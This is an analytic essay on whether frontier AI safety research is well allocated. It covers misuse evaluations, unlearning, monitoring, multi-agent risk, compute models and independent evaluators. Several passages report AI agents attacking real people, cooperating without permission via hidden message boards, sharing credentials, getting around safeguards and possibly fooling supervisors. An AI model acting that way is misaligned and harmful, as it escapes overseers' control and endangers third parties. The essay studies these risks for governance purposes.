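Developers can do some things that nobody else can. Anthropic had access to the conversations that made the Claude study possible, and it could publish regular figures on which decisions people and companies hand over to its models. Developers also decide whether a model flatters its users or helps them think, and whether it gives honest answers about the power of AI companies.

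But a frontier developer is poorly placed to guard against the wider problem. It earns more when customers delegate more, and if it slowed down alone, it would be in the same position as the owner of the hammer company. It would also have no democratic mandate to decide how much influence the public should keep, and by making that decision it would already be exercising a good deal of the power in question.

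Governments control most of the remedies. They set taxes, regulate employment and ownership, and can require a human official to make certain decisions. But they also have a conflict of interest, as the finance ministry's choices show, and a country may be afraid to keep people in charge of its armed forces if its rivals don't. Voters can still punish a government that neglects them, which is a good reason to settle rules about taxes and official decisions before the government stops needing voters' work.

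Measurement should come first because it costs little and is useful even if the critics are right. National statistics offices already survey employers about jobs and pay, and could add questions about who makes decisions and how often people overrule AI. If they wait until AI makes most decisions, they will have no earlier figures for comparison.

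## Could the present concentration of effort be justified?

A defender of the present distribution of effort can accept that company tests focus on biological, chemical and cyber risk, and that many safety papers study attacks on models. By the marginal test, this is a mistake only if the next researcher would do more good elsewhere. The best case for the status quo is that misuse is severe and close, that work against it also protects against other risks, that other institutions can handle some of what remains, and that research on poorly understood dangers is often wasted.

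### Biological and cyber misuse

Severity is the easiest part of the case to defend. An engineered disease could spread around the world after a single release, so one successful attacker might be enough. It is less clear how much a chatbot would help that attacker.

Language models do well on written biology tests, but until recently there was little evidence on whether they help beginners in a real laboratory. The few earlier hands-on studies were small (ten participants or fewer), short, or both. Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without language models. Both groups attempted five tasks chosen to represent reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the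 people with models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

About four people succeeded with models and five without, so the trial doesn't show that models hurt performance. It was also too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. If models had doubled the success rate to 13%, the trial would have missed the effect more often than not, though it would almost certainly have detected a jump to 30%. The result is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect on novices in mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about newer models, and it doesn't cover expert teams, who are the focus of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

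The evidence on hacking is stronger. In a simulation called The Last Ones, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 initially finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and three times in AISI's later results.

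Ten attempts are too few to distinguish two successes from three, and even the rise from three to six could be luck. The first complete attacks are harder to dismiss, but the simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra was more demanding in one respect, because the model had to gain access itself.

These abilities also spread quickly. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, gets as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. However, DeepSeek's V4-Pro does worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Cyber misuse is therefore urgent, but that supports some defences more than others. Filters on a company's chatbot won't stop a criminal who downloads a comparable model a few months later, whereas repairing a hospital's software would protect it from attacks using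 either model.

Defenders of the present concentration can also point out that hacking is easy to measure. AISI can count the steps a model completes in a simulated attack, so a developer can find out whether a safeguard works. But these simulations measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack, and several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved attacks on targets that nobody had chosen. In biology, good answers to written questions, which are easy to measure, turned out to be weak evidence of success in the lab. Some neglected risks may be hard to measure mainly because few people have tried. For example, testing whether an agent joins a rule-breaking group would be fairly cheap.

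### Benefits for other pathways

Some research on misuse also helps with other risks. Delaney and colleagues point out that robustness can protect a model from manipulation by other AI systems as well as by people. This matters because many safety plans use one model to supervise another, and those plans fail if the supervised model can fool its supervisor.

Unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a model, could have even broader benefits. In one experiment, researchers reduced a model's score on questions about dangerous biology and hacking almost to the level of random guessing, with little loss of ability elsewhere. Developers might use the same method to remove what a model knows about its own training and oversight, so it would have more trouble planning around them. Unlike a filter, unlearning would still be effective in a stolen copy of the weights, although a thief might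 be able to train the knowledge back in.

Interpretability could help with almost any risk that comes from a model's hidden goals. Researchers have found concepts such as deception and unsafe code inside a medium-sized model, and changed its behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. They claimed only that the method could plausibly be useful for safety.

This shared work helps most with the risks from internal deployment and disobedient agents, because monitoring and interpretability can apply to a model whoever is using it. Even there, jailbreak research would not have closed the network connection that Anthropic's models used to reach the internet. During a routine cyber evaluation meant to test for misuse, AISI did discover that agents were attacking real people, but only after the agents had acted.

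The present work helps less with groups of agents. A robust agent may ignore a malicious message from another agent, but having a second model supervise the first is of little use if the two collude. Preventing the theft of model weights is mostly a job for security engineers, though unlearning may offer some protection.

Robustness does not protect against gradual disempowerment and could even speed it up. Delaney and colleagues note that robustness lets companies sell AI for higher-stakes work. For example, a model that resists all jailbreaks is a better replacement for a civil servant.

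### Work that others could do

A company needn't do research that others can do better. Delaney and colleagues think universities are well suited to interpretability research, because it doesn't require the largest models and produces publishable papers. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, so that approach will get attention even if companies ignore it. An outside funder may also do more good by backing ideas that differ from the companies' own.

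Companies can justify a narrow portfolio by leaving some risks to others, but only if the others do the work. Governments hold most of the tools against gradual disempowerment but have barely begun to measure it. Outsiders cannot, however, properly do the work on internal deployment, because only the developer can see what its unreleased models are doing.

Interaction between different companies' agents falls between the two. Testing it may require competitors to work together, and Delaney and colleagues mention competition law and trade secrets as possible obstacles. These obstacles don't seem insurmountable, because companies already have a body for cooperating on safety, the Frontier Model Forum, and the law often allows cooperation that benefits the public.

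Outsiders may also be needed on subjects that companies already cover. A developer that designs its own tests has a reason to make them easy to pass. Paying an independent tester helps only partly, because a strict tester may lose business, as financial auditors can. A government could therefore reasonably fund tests for biological misuse even though every large developer runs its own.

### The case for waiting

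Research on a vague risk can easily fail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, spent years on agent foundations, which tries to define concepts such as agency and optimisation mathematically. It has since moved away from this work because it doubted that results would come in time. Delaney and colleagues also expected research on power-seeking to become easier once AI systems began to seek power.

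Suppose research on a poorly understood risk has a 10% chance of success today and a 50% chance in three years, when people can observe the problem. Waiting is better if there is more than a 20% chance that the later research will still come in time. For a simple precaution that would work 40% of the time today and 50% later, waiting is better only if that chance exceeds 80%. This is a reason to wait before developing broad theories of gradual disempowerment, but not before taking simple precautions such as separating agents from each other or checking that a test network is closed.

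Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reaches a conclusion less favourable to waiting. Gan models one company whose AI advances over 18 months from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At first, half its computing power goes to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, and safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces the danger at every later moment:

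hazard = (hazard without safety knowledge) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves all later hazard, so knowledge gained in month 2 protects the company for 16 months, while knowledge gained in month 17 protects it for one. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the period.

With no change in the shares, Gan sets this probability at 75%, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator then lets safety research take enough computing power that customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If safety gets a constant 14.8% of the total, the probability falls to about 58%. If safety instead gets more than a third at the start and drops back to 5% by the time capabilities are halfway to the endpoint, the probability falls to 51% with the same loss to customers. This front-loaded plan roughly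 halves H, from 1.39 to 0.71. When the initial probability is 25%, the same plan reduces it to 14%.

Waiting could still make sense if safety research became more productive fast enough. In Gan's baseline, productivity would have to grow by more than 5.5% a month to justify increasing safety's computing power relative to customers'. Even a threefold improvement over the 18 months would not be enough.

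These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. If the research were only a quarter as productive, a constant safety share of 14.5% would lower the risk only from 97.9% to 96.8%. The baseline also assumes that early knowledge keeps its full value as models improve, that the danger ends after the 18 months, and that a competitor's only effect is to limit delay. Gan presents the figures as consequences of one scenario, not as estimates of the real risk.

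The model also has only one stock of safety knowledge, S. A better method of supervising agents and a better-isolated test network would both add to S, so Gan's results apply to the total amount and timing of safety work, but not to how to divide it among pathways. Unsuccessful research adds nothing to S, even if it starts early.

The present total seems small by this standard. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on rough labels, that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. Gan would take the extra computing power from capability research if that research used more than about 64% of the total. Anthropic may be above that threshold, since at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. But that figure includes serving free users, so capability research alone may use less than 64%.

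### What companies gain from each kind of research

A simpler explanation for the present distribution is that companies do the safety research that benefits them. Delaney and colleagues asked whether each research area would improve the company's reputation, whether it would help with regulation, and whether it would make the product more useful. The table shows their answers for the largest area and for three areas they expected to stay small. Model organisms are AI systems that researchers build to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. Safety by design means replacing present methods of building AI with ones that are safer from the start.

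| Research area | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer answers that might break the law | Much more helpful models |
| Multi-agent safety | Hard to tell which company to blame | Unclear responsibility makes rules hard to write | Agents that cooperate well are valuable |
| Model organisms | Little gain, and might cause alarm | Could prompt new rules or legal liability | Few lessons for better products |
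| Safety by design | Little public attention | Too speculative to require | Unlikely to help soon |

For multi-agent safety, the September 2024 prediction held for almost two years. In August 2026, system cards still contained almost no tests of groups of agents, though OpenAI and Anthropic did more work on multi-agent safety after the attack on Hugging Face. The timing fits the incentives, because all the attacking agents belonged to OpenAI and it was clear which company to blame. A failure among several companies' agents would still raise the question of who was responsible.

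The prediction also seems right so far for safety by design. It has no heading of its own among the ten main topics in the count of conference papers, and the topics that could include it total at most 34 of the 2,328 papers, unless the classifier put some safety-by-design papers under a broader heading. Model organisms are harder to judge, since they could be classed under deception, red-teaming or evaluations in later counts. Delaney and colleagues also allowed that model organisms might be an exception, because Anthropic's researchers pioneered the method and might continue regardless.

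Interpretability fits the theory less well. Customers hardly notice it, yet it was the second-largest area in the companies' papers. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may be the reason, though they left such values out of their three tests.

Economic competition offers a second explanation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that a company gains customers by fixing common faults, such as made-up answers, but not by preventing a rare catastrophe. Competitors can also copy the results of safety research without paying for it. As evidence, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question's examples also included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the same share wanted more, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout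 takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. A change of wording is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the survey did not cover how to divide safety research among different catastrophes.

Trout's theory also does not easily explain why all the large developers test for biological weapons risks, since preventing an engineered epidemic does little for a chatbot's sales. Fear of regulation and of a ruined reputation probably explains this testing better than competition for customers does. The same fears could prompt work on other risks if a failure were just as easy to imagine and to blame on one company.

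Trout proposes creating such pressure by requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer or a mutual they own together. An insurer that had to pay for any disaster would care less about which kind of safety research sells products. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which could profit from such a law, although it did not fund the research.

The companies' incentives weaken one common defence of the present distribution, that the companies know their models best and must already have weighed the risks against each other. But they don't prove that the distribution is wrong, because a company may study biological misuse to please regulators and still spend its money where it does the most good.

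## How could a claim of neglect be checked?

A claim of neglect could be checked against what companies spend on each pathway, which safeguards they have, whether their frameworks covered past incidents before they happened, what outsiders find in private records, and what experts think. These would be better evidence than a shortage of papers or a company's self-interest, neither of which proves that a pathway is neglected. Each kind of evidence can mislead, so a claim is much stronger if several kinds support it.

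### Staff, money and computing power

The most direct check would be for developers to report the staff, money and computing power they devote to each pathway. Most public figures are totals. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, but this doesn't show how the money will be divided between work on jailbreaks and work on isolating agents. The same article repeats a film's claim that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety, while *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment alone. Both figures can be right only if they are based on different definitions of safety work, so a disclosure rule would first have to define the term.

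Even good staffing figures would not be enough to show neglect, because neglect depends on what more effort would achieve. Suppose a company has 200 people working on chatbot misuse and five on groups of agents, and adds five people to each team. A year later, the success rate of testers' jailbreaks has fallen from 10% to 9%, and the rate at which agents join a rule-breaking group has fallen from 40% to 20%. If the tests reflect real risk, this would be good evidence that the company had neglected groups of agents. If the second rate had stayed at 40%, the problem might just be hard, and five people might have been enough.

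Shared work makes the figures easy to manipulate. A company could list a 30-person monitoring team as 30 people on one pathway, 10 on each of three, or 30 on each of three. Reporting such teams separately would be better. Low spending can also mean a company has found a cheap solution, such as giving each agent its own software store.

Converting everything into a single risk score would not remove these difficulties. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that such scores can give a false sense of precision, especially when organisations use them to divide resources among very different risks.

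### A coverage table

A coverage table asks five questions about each pathway. For multi-agent risk at the four largest developers, the public record gives these answers:

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do the companies' frameworks name it? | No | None of the four lists interaction among many agents |
| Does it have a threshold? | No | None of the four has set one |
| Do developers test for it before internal use? | Little sign of it | In August 2026, system cards, which come out with a release, described only two kinds of multi-agent test |
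| Have outsiders tested the safeguards? | Partly | METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in systems that monitor agents, which are only part of the defence against groups |
| Do developers report incidents? | Partly | OpenAI published a report on the July attack, but the public heard about the June message board only after that attack |

Biological misuse is much less neglected. All four companies have thresholds for it, and the nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

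*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles for managing agents, and people from all four companies contributed to it in a personal capacity. The companies therefore can't explain the difference by saying that nobody had thought of multi-agent risk. The Consensus does add that safety practices for groups of agents are still being researched.

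Ziosi and colleagues offer a better explanation. Safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do. They pay less systematic attention to its affordances, such as its tools, permissions and connections. The software store where OpenAI's agents first left each other messages was an affordance, so a search for dangerous abilities would not have found it.

Engineers in other industries have methods that might have identified the risk of isolated agents communicating. In a hazard and operability study, they take each feature of a system, apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less", and ask what could cause each change and what would follow. Applying "more" to communication among isolated agents leads them to ask what happens if the agents find a way to talk.

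However, Ziosi and colleagues list several unsolved problems in identifying AI risks this way. Engineers developed many of these methods for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour, and the methods work less well when many parts interact. Working backwards from a disaster to its causes can help with very uncertain risks, but it works poorly for competition and other complex interactions. Developers also lack a systematic way to identify events that have never happened. Even when they know which safeguard should stop an event, they often can't tell how well it works, because many AI safeguards have hardly any record of use.

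A coverage table includes only the pathways that somebody thought of, so a long list can look more complete than it is. A company could also get a "yes" in every row with little effort, by setting a threshold that no model will reach and running an easy test. A "no" may be harmless if a general safeguard already covers the risk. For example, strong network isolation would protect against groups of agents even if the framework never mentioned them. The rows on tests and safeguards deserve more weight than the rows on naming and thresholds, since the Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

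### Incidents and the frameworks in force

A backward test starts with an incident and checks whether the company's framework at the time had named its cause. This is harder to manipulate than a coverage table, because the company wrote the framework before the incident. For the attack on Hugging Face, the relevant document is the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

| Cause of the July 2026 attack | Did the framework name it as a risk? |
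|---|---|
| The agents could hack real systems | Yes, with thresholds |
| They were willing to get around safeguards | Yes, as a research category without thresholds |
| They cooperated without permission | No |
| They shared credentials, and staff let the test continue after finding a message board | No, since these are not abilities of a model |

A "no" in this table suggests that the company overlooked the danger, while a "yes" means that it recognised the danger but guarded against it too weakly to stop it. OpenAI had both problems in July.

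The answer depends heavily on how one describes the cause. OpenAI's governance framework, published two months before the attack, names loss of control. Anyone who describes the attack as loss of control will conclude that OpenAI foresaw it, but the description "agents recruiting each other on a message board" matches nothing in either document. The test would be fairer if someone who hasn't read the framework wrote down the causes and someone else then looked for them.

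Naming a risk also doesn't help if tests for it come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The agents' unauthorised messages had begun during a training run in May. A backward test should therefore check when the framework required testing, as well as which risks it named.

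Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking or for groups of agents. It would therefore fail the backward test if hackers again divided an attack among Claude agents, as they did in the espionage campaign disclosed in 2025.

One or two famous incidents are a small sample. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If OpenAI's frameworks had listed nearly all the causes of those 80 incidents, the claim that the frameworks overlook important risks would look weak. But a plaintiff chooses incidents that help its case. Public databases are biased in a different way, because they rely largely on voluntary reports and tend to include incidents that attracted attention.

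The backward test also can't reveal neglect of pathways with no known incident to examine, such as weight theft and gradual disempowerment.

### Outside assessment with private facts

An outsider with access to internal records could discover that a company does important work it never publishes, or that a promised safeguard doesn't exist. Most outside testers have had far less access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some had only days to study a new model, down from weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits.

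Good tests are also expensive. The head of one evaluation company told Axios that a harder hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said many of these limits exist because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

Evaluators have still disagreed with developers in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey that METR considered too small and coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

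In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic has gone further in doing this. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly criticise those redactions. SecureBio, however, needs approval to publish.

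An earlier METR project shows how much redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

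Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing the causes of the speedup could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

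OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards.

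This falls short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

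Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

Access to employees is especially important for detecting neglect, because work that nobody does leaves few records. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

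The design of these assessments limits what they can reveal about neglect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. This works well when the developer has made a claim, but it may not have made any about a neglected pathway. None of the four OpenAI projects focuses mainly on groups of agents. METR has the best chance of noticing them anyway, because it can set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

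Evaluators' independence is another concern. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work and also runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators criticised this kind of tie in an open letter. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it acknowledges in *Featured Research* that companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Ziosi and colleagues mention possible remedies, including shared funding, a regulator that assigns auditors in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

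Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, should depend less on companies' goodwill. But if auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, they could approve one whose framework omits an entire pathway. To detect neglect, they would also need to examine budgets and ask what the framework is missing.

### Expert judgement

Experts can consider evidence that can't be put in a table, such as how promising a line of research looks. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees whether the community working on such risks should put more or fewer resources into various problems. Attendees answered on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), and the organisers published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them.

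AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, got the highest average, +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more effort on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. One respondent argued that national security agencies would probably deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism but were more likely to be a source of authoritarian risk, so outsiders should concentrate on that risk.

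The score for misaligned AI is much less informative than the other score. If answers typically differed from the average by about one point, the margin of error for 59 people would be roughly a quarter of a point either way, so −0.14 is hardly different from zero. The score also averages two groups that disagreed. People who expected AI capable of most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

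Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that the sample came largely from one like-minded group, which represented perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had also recommended memos that promoted work on human takeover, so the survey might partly have measured what attendees had just read. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. He accepted that the effect was real but thought Kulveit had exaggerated it.

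Kulveit also considered the question ambiguous. Suppose two people agree that human takeover deserves the most extra effort and misaligned AI somewhat less. One imagines a growing budget and answers +2 for human takeover and +1 for misaligned AI. The other imagines a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another, and answers +1 and −1. Their average for misaligned AI is zero, although they agree about the priorities. The question tests whether moving effort would reduce risk only if people assume a fixed budget.

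Agreement among published expert reports can be misleading too. Casper, who says that company tests focus on biological, chemical and cyber risk, also co-wrote the paper by Ziosi and colleagues and was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus. Agreement among these three sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated ones.

A better survey would include academics, security officials and critics of the summit's consensus, and would ask them how many of 100 researchers they would move from work on jailbreaks to work on groups of agents. But people may spread effort too evenly, as Elga and colleagues found, which would make small fields look more neglected than they are. The survey could instead ask what one more researcher would achieve on each problem in a year, and the organisers could later compare the answers with the results.
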